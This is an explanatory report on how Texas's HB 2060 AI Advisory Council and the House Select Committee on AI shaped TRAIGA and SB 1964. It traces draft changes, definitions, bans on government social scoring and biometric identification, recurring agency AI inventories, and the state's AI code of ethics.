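# From the HB 2060 advisory council to TRAIGA: the council's influence on Texas AI law

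## What was the HB 2060 advisory council and what did it produce?

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, is a state law that prohibits certain uses of AI by businesses and government bodies. The Texas attorney general enforces it. Its author, Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative from Southlake, had written a smaller AI law two years earlier. That law, House Bill 2060 of 2023, created a temporary Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to study how state agencies used AI, and Capriglione co-chaired the council. The case for treating TRAIGA as the council's work depends on what the council had the authority to study and what it produced, rather than on Capriglione's role in both.

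The main dates are these:

- 12 June 2023: Governor Greg Abbott signs HB 2060, according to the Colorado County Citizen's *Governor establishes AI advisory council*.
- 23 February 2024: Abbott appoints four of the council's seven members.
- 21 March 2024: the council holds its first substantive meeting.
- April 2024: the Texas House forms a separate Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies, with Capriglione as chair.
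- 1 July 2024: state agencies' inventories of their automated systems fall due.
- 1 December 2024: the council's final report falls due.
- 23 December 2024: Capriglione files the first version of TRAIGA, HB 1709.
- 1 January 2025: the advisory council ceases to exist.
- 14 March 2025: Capriglione files a second version, HB 149.
- 22 June 2025: HB 149 becomes law.
- 1 January 2026: TRAIGA takes effect.

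TRAIGA's filing and enactment dates come from the entries *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* and *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

The gaps between these dates follow from the Texas legislative calendar. The legislature meets in regular session for 140 days, starting in January of odd-numbered years. Between sessions, committees study questions assigned by the leaders of each chamber and publish reports for the next session. During a session, a committee can replace the text of a filed bill with its own version, called a committee substitute. The Senate Committee on Business and Commerce did this to TRAIGA on 21 May 2025, by a vote of 11 to 0 (Texas Legislature, *Committee Substitute for H.B. No. 149*, 2025). The enrolled version is the final text that both chambers have passed and that goes to the governor. The session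 that passed TRAIGA opened on 14 January 2025, about six weeks after the council's report was due and two weeks after the council ceased to exist.

### The mandate: state agencies only

Texas agencies were using AI well before 2023. A 2019 law, Senate Bill 64, had encouraged them to consider it. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023) reports the HB 2060 sponsors' complaint that the legislature had very few tools for overseeing the results. The Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, had run a center to help agencies adopt AI since 2020. *In Texas, Use of AI in Government Comes Under Scrutiny*, a Texas Tribune article reprinted by Undark, reports that participation was voluntary and that nobody kept close track of what agencies deployed. HB 2060 passed the House by 137 votes to 10 and the Senate by 30 to 1.

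The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2060*, as enrolled, gave the council seven seats. The speaker of the House appointed one representative, and the lieutenant governor appointed one senator. The two legislators co-chaired the council, which met only when they called it. DIR's executive director, or a designee, held a third seat. The governor appointed the other four members: an academic specializing in ethics, an academic specializing in AI, an expert on law enforcement's use of AI, and an expert in constitutional and legal rights. Members were unpaid, and DIR provided administrative support.

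The council had three duties:

1. Assess whether the state government needed a code of ethics for AI.
2. Review the inventories that agencies submitted, looking at the systems' effect on residents' constitutional and legal rights and at the benefits, liabilities and risks for the state.
3. Recommend steps that agencies could take on their own, without new legislation.

The council's report to the legislature had to summarize the findings from the inventories and the recommendations of relevant national bodies. It also had to assess how government AI affected residents' liberty, finances, livelihood and privacy. The council had to recommend any policies necessary to protect privacy, prevent unfair discrimination by government systems, and promote workforce knowledge of AI and the development of ethical systems in state government. It could also include anything else it considered relevant.

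All of the specific items concern government. The council's subject was AI that state agencies developed, employed or procured, so private companies were relevant only as vendors. No duty in HB 2060 covered a bank's lending model or a private employer's hiring software, though the catch-all clause would have let the council comment on such things, and perhaps it did. Anyone who claims that TRAIGA's rules for companies came from the council has to account for this limit.

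The duty to file inventories also applied only to agencies in the executive and legislative branches, not to the courts or local governments. (Digital Policy Alert's *Terminated Act relating to the creation of the artificial intelligence advisory council* mistakenly lists the judicial branch instead of the legislative.) The council could study issues and make recommendations, but it could not make policy.

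### Seven members, nine months

Trade reporter Rae DeShong's *Capriglione and Parker to Co-Chair AI Advisory Council* lists the full membership. House Speaker Dade Phelan appointed Capriglione. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick appointed Tan Parker, a Republican senator from Flower Mound who had sponsored HB 2060 in the Senate. Amanda Crawford served on the council as DIR's executive director.

The governor's four choices were John Bash, Mark Stone, Dean Teffer and Angela Wilkins. Bash, a lawyer in private practice, was the U.S. attorney for the Western District of Texas from 2017 to 2020. Stone was chief information officer of the Texas A&M University System and held a doctorate in ethics from a Baptist seminary. Teffer was a cybersecurity specialist, and Wilkins directed Rice University's Ken Kennedy Institute, which works on AI and computing. These biographies come mainly from the Office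 of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Four To Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* (2024), which does not match people to seats. Stone fits the ethics seat fairly well, as Wilkins does the AI seat and Bash the legal-rights seat. That would leave Teffer as the expert on AI in law enforcement, although the governor's office mentioned no police work in his biography.

Abbott named his four members on 23 February 2024, almost five months after HB 2060's deadline of 1 October 2023. The law had also required the council to hold its first meeting by 1 November 2023, which would have left thirteen months before its report was due. The full council had a little over nine. It also had one week to prescribe the form that agencies would use for their inventories, which the law required by 1 March 2024, but its first substantive meeting took place three weeks after that date.

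Because of the delay, the council lost the autumn and winter, when it could have heard witnesses and thought about the form before agencies had to fill it in. It still had five months to read the inventories before the report, since they were due on 1 July regardless of the delay.

### What an agency had to disclose

The inventory reports were the part of HB 2060 most likely to produce new information. Before the bill passed, Texas agencies had to check that their technology met safety requirements in state law, but they did not have to disclose what kind of technology they had or how they used it.

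The Senate Research Center's example of agency AI, a chatbot called Larry, shows what the new duty involved. The Texas Workforce Commission turned to Larry, which was named after the agency's late head Larry Temple, during a surge of unemployment claims in March 2020. Staff wrote the answers in advance, and the software matched each user's question to the best one. Larry had handled more than 21 million questions before a new version replaced it in March 2023, Undark reported.

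For a system of this kind, an agency had to give:

- the name of the system and its vendor, if any;
- its general capabilities, including foreseeable ones outside the planned use, and whether it had or might have independent decision-making power;
- the kinds of data going in (in Larry's case, the public's questions about unemployment benefits), how the agency collected and processed them, and what data the system was likely to generate;
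- whether an independent third party had tested it, whether it had a known bias, or whether nobody had tested it for bias;
- its purpose, the decisions it would make or support, and its intended benefits, with any supporting research;
- how the agency secured the data and whether it meant to share data or access with anyone else;
- the costs of buying and running it, any savings, and the sources of funding, including free products from vendors.

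The agency also had to classify each system as an "automated final decision system", which reaches decisions without human intervention, or an "automated support decision system", which informs a human who decides. HB 2060 defined an automated decision system as an algorithm that uses data-based analytics to make or support governmental decisions, judgments or conclusions. Larry explained how to claim benefits but did not rule on claims, so it is debatable whether it met that definition at all. Unless the council's form settled such cases, two agencies with similar chatbots could have reported them differently, which would make any total drawn from the inventories uncertain.

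Agencies sent the inventories to DIR, the council, and the standing committees of both chambers responsible for state agency technology. Legislators could therefore learn from the data without relying on the council's report.

### What the agencies told the council

DIR, the Department of Transportation (TxDOT), the Workforce Commission and the Teacher Retirement System testified on 21 March 2024. The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers and agency leaders experiment, ponder policies for an AI future* (2024) has the fullest account of the three-hour session. Jennie Hoelscher, a privacy attorney at DIR, said some agencies tightly restricted AI while others were very open to employees using generative tools such as ChatGPT. Her colleague John Hoffman said agencies mostly used AI to get more done with limited resources. TxDOT was testing or using AI to detect road incidents, manage user access,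 process invoices and analyze video from traffic cameras. It was also looking at chatbots, fleet assessment and predicting where crashes were likely.

Capriglione was struck by the invoices, and told a conference audience that same day that one agency had cut the work from two or three weeks to 13 seconds. In a later interview he attributed the saving to TxDOT and gave the new time as 27 seconds. The difference is trivial in practice, but both figures are a politician's recollection of testimony, not measurements the council published.

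The council met again in May and June. DeShong's *State Agencies Due to Submit AI Inventories* lists the witnesses for all three meetings but omits the Workforce Commission. The witnesses added after March came from the agencies for education, employee retirement, family and protective services, health and human services, public safety, criminal justice and insurance, and from the attorney general's office. This group's work is more sensitive than the first group's because it includes running prisons, investigating child abuse and administering public benefits, where an automated error could deprive someone of their liberty or livelihood. The article refers readers to videos of the meetings on the council's website but does not summarize what these witnesses said.

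Some of the same agencies testified about their use of AI before the Senate Committee on Business and Commerce on 27 August 2024. An information officer from the attorney general's office said a tool for sifting long child support cases saved workers at least an hour a week. Crawford told the committee that more than 100 of the 145 state agencies used AI in some form, The Texas Tribune reported. DIR's figure for 2022 was "more than one third."

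Capriglione also gave two counts of individual uses. In WFAA's *A North Texas lawmaker says AI will impact Texas jobs*, he said agencies had documented almost 700 use cases, most of them in cybersecurity. Government Technology's *Privacy, Responsibility Discussed at Inaugural AI Summit* reports that he told an AI conference in Austin there were more than 500 applications, and that he credited the data to the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus. The numbers may come from different surveys, and only the first sounds like a product of the HB 2060 inventories. Neither shows how many systems influenced decisions about particular people, which the council's review of legal rights was meant to address.

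The WFAA interview also shows how easily the council's work can be confused with other work by the same people. Capriglione described experts producing a fake news alert about a gunman near polling places in Southlake, as a demonstration for "the committee." WFAA presented this as part of the council's inquiry, but Capriglione was by then also chairing the House select committee, and the demonstration may well have taken place there.

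### The final report

According to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025), the council submitted its report in December 2024 and then disbanded, and its findings informed the 2025 bills. The article did not describe the findings or link them to any clause in a bill. A search for the report found no copy, so its counts and recommendations are unknown.

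Two other documents from that winter also leave out the council's findings. The Texas Senate Committee on Business and Commerce had instructions to monitor those findings. The AI chapter of its *Interim Report to the 89th Legislature* (2024), dated 20 December, nearly three weeks after the council's deadline, describes the council's assignment and notes that DIR gave an update on its work with the council. It cites the text of HB 2060 but no council report. A month later, the policy group Texas 2036 published *The Future of AI in Texas* (2025), an overview for a civic audience that links to the council's website and summarizes its task but gives no results. These omissions suggest that the report had little effect on public discussion in the weeks when legislators were filing bills, though they don't show that it was missing or late.

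The best evidence of what the council meant to recommend therefore comes from the start of its work. Hours after the March meeting, Parker said the discussion had produced at least seven or eight ideas for bills, and Capriglione put the number at ten or a dozen. The Tribune reported that the options under consideration included making one state agency responsible for writing AI policy, setting up a separate AI policy office, and adopting new measures on data privacy and cybersecurity.

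Parker's announcement, the Texas Senate's *Texas AI Advisory Council Advances AI Governance* (2024), emphasized ethics most. HB 2060 required the council to assess whether the state needed a code of ethics. After one morning of testimony, Parker was already writing about the code's development as if the answer were yes, and he included a code in SB 1964, the bill on government AI that he filed a year later. The announcement is decent evidence of one co-chair's position in March 2024, but not of what the council's seven members agreed on in December.

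### A proposal to repeat the exercise

In the 2025 session, Representative Brian Harrison filed a bill to set up an almost identical council. The Texas Legislature's *Texas House Bill HB3808* (2025) reuses HB 2060's definitions, three duties and inventory requirements nearly word for word, with later dates. Agencies would have filed new inventories by 1 July 2026, and the council would have reported by 1 December 2026 and lasted until September 2029.

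Harrison's HB 3808 no longer required the experts on ethics and AI to be academics. It also called for the "least stringent" policies necessary to protect residents, where HB 2060 had called for policies "necessary" to protect them. The new council would also have run a "learning laboratory" in which agencies, businesses, nonprofits and open-source projects could test AI under one-year agreements, renewable once. These agreements might reduce participants' civil penalties or give them a chance to correct violations first.

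No record of a final vote on HB 3808 was found with its text. The council that Texas did create that year, the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, came from TRAIGA instead. HB 3808 is odd because it came only a few months after the first council reported, yet it would have required agencies to complete the same inventory again and a new panel to consider whether the state needed a code of ethics, without mentioning any answer the first council had given. Harrison may simply have found the 2023 text a convenient template, but he would have had little reason to raise these questions again if he thought the 2024 report had settled them.

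## What part did the council and the House Select Committee play in drafting TRAIGA?

The advisory council studied AI in state agencies, but the first drafts of TRAIGA dealt mostly with private companies. The House select committee's remit covered both. Capriglione chaired the committee while he co-chaired the council, so the fact that he wrote the bill doesn't show which body's work he drew on. The drafts and the legislature's explanations of the bill are better evidence.

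### The select committee

House Speaker Dade Phelan formed the select committee on 2 April 2024, twelve days after the council's first substantive meeting. He asked it to examine how public and private actors used AI, study the effects on sectors such as employment and health care, and recommend legislation. Besides Capriglione, National Law Review listed four members, Jeff Leach, Oscar Longoria, Angelia Orr and Armando Walle, none of whom sat on the council.

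The committee's first hearing, on 29 April, ran for more than five hours. According to the committee's minutes, it covered the basics of AI, national security, elections, the dangers of AI, cybersecurity, and the differing views of industry and advocacy groups. The last topic had the most bearing on rules for companies. The Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies' *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024) summarizes what four witnesses said about it:

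- Renzo Soto of TechNet, a technology industry group, wanted restrictions tailored to specific high-risk uses, and preferably one federal framework.
- Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports wanted audits for bias, disclosure when people deal with AI, and a right to opt out of AI decisions or appeal them.
- Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology wanted anyone turned down for a job, mortgage or apartment because of an AI system to receive an explanation.
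- Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin, a digital civil liberties group, warned against hasty laws but wanted protection from existing harms in areas such as hiring and rental pricing.

The report came out on 16 May, 17 days after the hearing. Its introduction says that including a recommendation "does not signify endorsement," but its conclusion urges the House to seriously consider many of the recommendations as it worked on a statewide AI framework, without specifying which ones. Staff used a large language model to summarize the testimony and pick out key recommendations, and people then edited the results. The lists are therefore a fair guide to what witnesses wanted but a poor basis for matching exact phrases to the bill.

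A second hearing, on 1 October, came closer to TRAIGA's eventual subject. The minutes list testimony on licensed and unlicensed industries, transportation, health care and recommendations for legislation, but don't record what anyone said. The May report had promised further reports, which the committee had the power to issue. The explanations that accompanied TRAIGA in 2025 mention the committee's testimony but don't cite a later report.

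### From duties on companies to bans on intent

A draft under Capriglione's name was circulating by about 1 November 2024. It placed duties on the developers who build AI systems, the distributors who put them on the market and the deployers who use them. Most of the duties applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made or contributed to a "consequential decision" about matters such as a person's job, loan, housing, insurance or medical care.

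All three groups had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination." Developers had to give deployers a written report on a system's proper uses, limitations and training data. Deployers had to assess each system's impact twice a year, assign trained people to oversee its decisions, and tell consumers which factors the system would use.

The draft also banned seven uses. Some bans depended on what a system could do, regardless of its purpose. One covered any system "capable of inferring" a person's emotions without that person's express consent, which, read literally, would have included many general-purpose chatbots.

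The bill Capriglione filed on 23 December, HB 1709 (the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*), kept this structure. It narrowed the high-risk category to systems whose output counted for more than any other factor in a decision. It also dropped the emotion ban, the human oversight duty and the consumer's right to sue over banned uses. Although these changes softened the draft, the bill raised the minimum fine from $5,000 to $50,000 for an ordinary violation that a company failed to correct.

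The larger change came in March 2025 with HB 149. AGORA's copy of the bill as filed contains no high-risk category, no duty of reasonable care and no requirement for impact assessments. Most of the remaining rules for companies were bans that depended on intent. The bill also dropped the exemption for small businesses, so it covered more companies, though it required much less of each.

| | Circulated draft | HB 1709 | HB 149 as filed | HB 149 as enacted |
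|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Impact assessments | Twice a year | Once a year | None | None |
| Discrimination by companies | Duty to guard against foreseeable risks | Duty to guard against foreseeable risks | Ban on intentional discrimination | Ban on intentional discrimination, with special treatment for insurers and banks |
| Consumer remedies | Lawsuits over banned uses; appeal and explanation of AI decisions | Appeal and explanation | Appeal and explanation | Complaint to the attorney general |
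| Time to correct a violation | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Fine for an ordinary uncorrected violation | $5,000–$10,000 | $50,000–$100,000 | $10,000–$12,000 | $10,000–$12,000 |

HB 149 as filed also banned AI systems that intentionally discriminated by political viewpoint, and restricted how online platforms could use AI to limit political speech. The version that the House passed, by Capriglione, Button and colleagues, replaced these provisions with a narrower ban on systems built or used with the "sole intent" of impairing someone's constitutional rights. That version also no longer included the consumer's right to appeal an AI decision.

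As enacted, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has four main bans that apply to private companies. They may not develop or deploy AI that:

- intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime;
- has the sole intent of impairing constitutional rights;
- is intended to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class.

The fourth ban covers developing or distributing systems with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes, and chatbots intentionally designed to imitate a child in sexual conversations.

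The enacted law retains from earlier drafts a presumption that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter," although nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care. The presumption made sense in HB 1709, where a company could earn it by carrying out its duties.

### What the change means for a biased hiring tool

Brookman told the select committee about a hiring algorithm that favored applicants who were named Jared or mentioned playing lacrosse. A large Texas employer could buy such a tool without knowing about the bias, and the tool could put women at a disadvantage.

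The circulated draft would have required the employer to check the tool for discrimination twice a year and tell applicants how it worked. If the employer discovered the bias, it would have had to stop using the tool and notify the authorities and affected applicants within ten days.

HB 1709 would have imposed similar duties if the tool's ranking outweighed every other factor in the hiring decision. It was unclear whether the bill covered applicants, because it listed employment among its consequential decisions but excluded people acting in an employment context from its definition of "consumer."

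Under the enacted law, the employer has not violated the discrimination ban because it did not intend to discriminate. A disparate impact, where a practice burdens one group more than others, is not enough by itself to prove intent under the law. Applicants can still bring claims under existing employment law.

The case against HB 1709 is that it would have turned an ordinary buyer of software into a regulated company, with paperwork for every high-risk system and fines of at least $50,000 for lapses the company failed to correct. The bill listed thirteen categories of consequential decisions, from criminal sentencing to utility services, which is hard to reconcile with Soto's request for narrow tailoring. Texas Policy Research's *HB 149 Legislative Priority* called even the much lighter HB 149, as filed, "far-reaching and prescriptive," citing its broad definitions and prohibited uses.

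The case for HB 1709 is that software can discriminate without anyone intending it, and that a rejected applicant has almost no way to find out. Brookman's other example was a Twitter photo-cropping tool that unintentionally favored people with lighter skin. The developer and the employer have the data needed to detect such bias, so it is reasonable to require them to check for it. The bill also exempted small businesses and gave companies 30 days to correct a violation.

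The criticism that the enacted law is too weak follows from the same point. The attorney general needs a consumer complaint before using the law's power to demand information from a company. But outside health care, the law does not require private companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI, so many of the people affected will have no reason to complain. They also cannot sue under TRAIGA themselves. A company has a defense if it finds a violation through its own testing. TRAIGA gives the attorney general new penalties for discrimination that was already unlawful, but it does little to uncover unintentional discrimination.

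### Tracing one definition

The definition of an AI system shows how hard it is to infer influence from wording. It changed several times:

1. HB 2060 (2023) required two abilities. A system had to perceive its environment through data and act on what it found, or imitate intelligent behavior, in pursuit of a goal. It also had to learn from the effects of its earlier actions.
2. The select committee's report (May 2024) traced this wording to a European Union expert group in 2019. It compared it with a newer definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD's definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The report said that more recent state laws preferred this version, but did not recommend adopting it.
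3. The circulated draft used HB 2060's definition almost unchanged, adding only the words "machine-based."
4. HB 1709 replaced it with machine learning and related technologies that train statistical models to do tasks normally associated with human intelligence. HB 149 kept that definition when Capriglione filed it and when the House passed it.
5. The Senate committee's substitute of 21 May 2025 introduced wording close to the OECD's, which became law.

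A credit-scoring model that a bank trains once and then leaves unchanged arguably falls outside HB 2060's definition, because it doesn't learn from the results of its own decisions. The enacted definition doesn't require such learning and would cover the model.

The select committee's report was probably not the direct source of the OECD definition in the final law. Capriglione, who chaired the committee, did not use the definition in the circulated draft or in either bill he filed. The Senate added it a year after the report. The enacted wording matches the definition in Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 word for word, including small departures from the OECD text. Someone working on the Senate version probably took it from Colorado's law or from another bill based on that law.

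The circulated draft contains a clear link to HB 2060, the law that created the advisory council, but that link does not come from the council's findings. The link was gone by the time Capriglione filed HB 1709.

### Where the rest of the text came from

Colorado's law is the closest match for much of the draft's treatment of private companies. Both require reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems, and the sentence stating the developer's duty is nearly identical in the two texts. Their lists of consequential decisions also overlap heavily.

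Other parts follow the European Union's AI Act. These include the ban on subliminal manipulation, the consumer's right to an explanation, and the rule that a company that puts its own trademark on a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties.

Witnesses at the select committee had asked for some of the same things, including explanations, appeals and checks for bias. Their testimony may have persuaded Capriglione that Texas needed such rules, even though he or his staff found the language elsewhere. It is less clear who persuaded him to drop most of them. HB 149 moved in the direction industry wanted, and the later provisions for insurers and banks seem to respond to those sectors' concerns, but the bill texts do not record who asked for each change.

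The legislature's account of the bill's origin credits the select committee and does not mention the advisory council. It appears in the Texas Senate Research Center's May 2025 analysis, as a statement of intent from the bill's author or sponsor, and is the closest thing in these documents to Capriglione's own explanation. The statement cites the select committee's view that Texas had an opportunity to set standards for responsible AI. It also says that witnesses before that committee and the House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency, both of which Capriglione chaired, had raised problems with unchecked AI systems.

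The House committee's analysis has nearly the same paragraph, so the two documents count as one piece of evidence. Such statements are short and partly promotional, and leaving out the council does not prove that it had no influence. This one also doesn't fit the final bill especially well, because it describes AI systems that may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias, while the bill bans only intentional discrimination.

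The council's final report is unlikely to have been a source for the first draft, which was circulating about a month before the report was due. But Capriglione could have used what he learned from the council's earlier work. By November, the council had held three meetings with state agencies, and the deadline for the agencies' inventories had passed four months earlier.

The names on the bill also point toward the select committee. Orr, one of its members, was among the five representatives named on the version of HB 149 that the House passed. Charles Schwertner sponsored the bill in the Senate, while Tan Parker, the council's other co-chair, pursued his own bill on government AI.

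The select committee has a stronger claim than the advisory council to have influenced the rules on private companies. It had the authority to study the subject, it heard testimony on the problems those rules addressed, and the bill's supporters cited it. It seems to have influenced the decision to legislate and the choice of topics more than the wording, since the most distinctive language came from Colorado and Europe. Neither the drafts nor the official explanations connect these rules to a finding or recommendation of the advisory council.

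### Passage and the threat of federal preemption

The House approved HB 149 by 146 votes to 3 on 23 April 2025, and the Senate approved it by 31 to 0 on 23 May, according to LegiPlex's *Texas House Bill HB149* (2025). Because the Senate had changed the bill, the House had to vote again, and it accepted the changes by 121 to 17.

Governor Abbott signed TRAIGA on 22 June. Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI rules, which could have blocked much of the law before it took effect. The U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

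In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not itself override any state law, since that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, and TRAIGA took effect as planned on 1 January 2026.

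## Which rules on government use of AI follow from the council's work?

The advisory council studied AI in state government, so its influence should be easiest to find in the rules for government bodies. Texas passed two laws containing such rules in 2025. TRAIGA, which also regulates companies, has a few, and SB 1964, which covers government AI and data, has many more. Both of the council's co-chairs worked on SB 1964. Parker wrote it and Capriglione sponsored it in the House, according to Texas Policy Research's *SB 1964*. Both bills passed their final votes on 30 May 2025.

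The table pairs each main rule with the most similar task that HB 2060 gave the council. A link is "documented" if a source connects the rule to the council's work, and "plausible" if the subjects match closely but no source connects them.

| Rule | Law | Council's nearest task | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling consumers they are dealing with AI | TRAIGA | None specific | Absent |
| Ban on social scoring | TRAIGA | Review effects on residents' rights | Absent |
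| Limits on biometric identification | TRAIGA | Recommend ways to protect privacy | Absent |
| AI as a factor in deciding whether an agency should continue | TRAIGA | Weigh the benefits and risks of agencies' systems | Plausible |
| Recurring inventory of agencies' AI | Both | Review the 2024 inventory reports | Plausible |
| Code of ethics | SB 1964 | Assess the need for a code | Documented for Parker, not for the whole council |
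| Standards for heightened scrutiny systems | SB 1964 | Review effects on residents' rights | Plausible |
| Public-sector sandbox | SB 1964 | None | Absent |
| Public Sector AI Systems Advisory Board | SB 1964 | None | Absent |

### TRAIGA's rules for government bodies

Under the final text of Capriglione's bill, a government agency that offers the public an AI system, such as a chatbot, must tell each consumer before or at the time of the interaction that they are dealing with AI, even if that is obvious. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, but the agency may provide it through a link. A "consumer" is a Texas resident acting in an individual or household context, so the agency must notify a laid-off worker asking about benefits but not an employer asking about payroll taxes.

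HB 2060 did not mention notices of this kind. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports had asked the select committee for them, so that committee is a more likely source than the advisory council.

The ban on social scoring covers AI systems that rate people by their behavior or personal characteristics in order to give them a score. A government body breaks the rule if the score leads, or may lead, to any of the following:

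- unfavorable treatment in a setting unrelated to the original behavior;
- treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior;
- infringement of a constitutional or legal right.

A city would probably violate the ban if it used AI to score residents on their unpaid parking fines and then used the scores to allocate places at a summer camp. A benefits agency that scored claimants on their past false claims would have a better defense, because the score and the decision concern the same program.

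The biometric rule bars a government body from using AI to identify a specific person from biometric data, or by gathering images from the internet, without that person's consent. It applies only if the gathering would infringe a right the person already has under the constitution or other law. The definition of biometric data excludes photographs, video and anything generated from them, so a face template computed from a driver's license photo seems to fall outside it. Collecting photos from social media could still trigger the rule.

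These two provisions are much closer to the European Union's AI Act than to anything in HB 2060. Article 5 of the EU act bans social scores that lead to unfavorable treatment in unrelated contexts, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. TRAIGA includes both conditions in nearly the same words and adds the condition about rights. Article 5 also bans building facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of facial images, and TRAIGA refers to the "targeted or untargeted gathering" of images.

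Both bans were already in HB 1709 and in the circulated draft, which came too early for the council's report to be a likely source. Both texts also applied the bans to companies. The council may have discussed police use of biometrics, since it had a seat for an expert on AI in law enforcement and heard from the public safety agency, but there is no record that it proposed either ban.

Hospital districts and public universities are exempt from both bans because TRAIGA excludes them from its definition of a "governmental entity." The notice rule applies to a "governmental agency," a term the act does not define, so a public university can't tell from the text whether the rule covers its admissions chatbot. Health care providers must tell patients about AI used in their treatment, with no exception for hospital districts.

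Funding may matter more than definitions in determining what agencies must do. TRAIGA lets a state agency skip a required action in any year when the legislature has not appropriated money specifically for that action. The agency must then report the omission and estimate the cost in its next budget request. This could excuse a missing chatbot notice but not social scoring, because the ban on social scoring does not require the agency to do anything. SB 1964 has no such clause.

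### From one inventory to a recurring one

HB 2060 required a one-time inventory, due in July 2024. The 2025 laws instead added AI to a technology review that each agency already had to complete for DIR. Under the Texas Government Code's *Information Resources Deployment Review*, agencies must complete the review by 31 March of every even-numbered year.

TRAIGA added AI systems to the list of items that the review must inventory. Beyond an inventory, SB 1964 requires agencies to identify their heightened scrutiny systems, explain the purpose of each AI system and the steps taken to reduce its risks, and analyze how it supports the agency's strategic plan. Both laws also amended the requirements for a separate report on agencies' technology infrastructure. For that report, TRAIGA requires an evaluation of AI that an agency uses or is considering, which partly preserves HB 2060's coverage of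 systems still under development.

For the 2024 inventory, agencies had to disclose whether anyone had tested a system for bias and what the system cost to buy and run. Neither 2025 law expressly requires those details for the new inventory, which also covers a different range of systems. HB 2060's broad definition of an automated decision system could include a fixed formula for ranking aid applicants. The new laws cover systems that infer how to produce their outputs, which would probably exclude the formula but include a chatbot that drafts letters and supports no decision.

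The AI inventory requirement is the closest match between TRAIGA and the council's work. The council's main source of evidence was a list of agencies' systems, and in the next session its co-chairs made such a list permanent. But there is no statement that the 2024 exercise persuaded them to do so. DIR's review already covered databases and applications, so a legislator who had never read an inventory report might have thought of adding AI to it.

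DIR put the new requirement into practice quickly. Industry Insider's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work* reports that David Escamilla, speaking for DIR's technology office, described the year's review at a board meeting on 21 May 2026. DIR had added questions about whether agencies' business applications used AI or involved heightened scrutiny systems, and what agencies were doing to reduce risk. Every agency completed the review between January and March.

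Even if every agency participates, their answers may be inconsistent because agencies classify their own systems. DIR expected to finish its report in the fall, but searches found no published copy. The report could provide the statewide overview missing for 2024.

TRAIGA also added AI to Texas's sunset reviews, in which a state commission periodically considers whether an agency should continue to exist. The commission must now assess how an agency uses AI and how that affects the agency's ability to do its job. For a regulator such as the insurance department, the commission must also assess how well the agency oversees AI use by the businesses it regulates. HB 2060 had required the council to weigh the benefits and risks of agencies' own systems, so the review of agencies' own AI use plausibly continues that work. None of the council's specific duties covered how agencies oversee businesses'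 use of AI.

### Did SB 1964 answer the question about a code of ethics?

HB 2060's first instruction to the advisory council was to assess whether state government needed a code of ethics for AI. TRAIGA, as enacted, does not create one. It gives the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council the general purpose of keeping AI ethical, but the new council cannot issue binding rules.

The enrolled text of SB 1964, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, requires DIR to write a code by rule and requires state agencies and local governments to adopt it. The code must cover human oversight, fairness and accuracy, transparency, data privacy and security, ways for people to seek redress, and how often agencies evaluate their systems. It must also align with the AI Risk Management Framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

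Parker's own statements are the best evidence of a link to the council. He anticipated a code in the March 2024 Texas Senate announcement, and when he filed SB 1964 a year later, his office listed the code first among the bill's key provisions. Parker therefore identified the task while co-chairing the council and later wrote the law that carried it out.

The idea of putting one agency in charge of AI policy, under consideration after the March meeting, also became law. SB 1964 gave DIR the power to write the rules, and another 2025 law, House Bill 2818, created an AI division within DIR. Because DIR had taken part in the council's work, it could have carried the council's knowledge forward even if few legislators read the final report.

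There are reasons to be cautious about crediting the council. The statement of intent in the Texas Senate Research Center's analysis of SB 1964 cites the NIST framework and does not mention the council. The House committee's analysis attributes the case for the bill to its sponsor and does not mention the council either. The code also binds local governments, whose systems the council had no duty to study. Harrison's HB 3808 would have had a new council consider the question again.

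Texas now has a code because of SB 1964, not TRAIGA. Whether the council recommended one remains unknown.

DIR's board adopted the code and the accompanying standards in February 2026, as part of Chapter 219 of the Texas Administrative Code. According to *TAC219 General Information*, guidance from the University of Texas at El Paso, the requirements include that people be able to review a system's inputs and outputs and switch it off if its results are harmful or inaccurate. Escamilla told DIR's board that the code covers generative AI as well as AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. DIR expected state agencies to adopt their own ethics policies by August 2026.

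HB 2060 had also called for policies to promote workforce knowledge of AI. SB 1964 requires DIR to produce training materials, and a separate law, House Bill 3512, requires AI awareness training for certain state and local employees. By early May 2026, DIR had certified 57 of the 87 training programs submitted and rejected 21.

### Which government systems face stricter rules?

SB 1964 reserves its strictest duties for heightened scrutiny systems. These are AI systems that their makers or users specifically intend to make a "consequential decision" on their own, or to be a controlling factor in one. A consequential decision has a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to a government service. A factor is "controlling" if it can change the outcome, or if officials act on it without meaningful human consideration.

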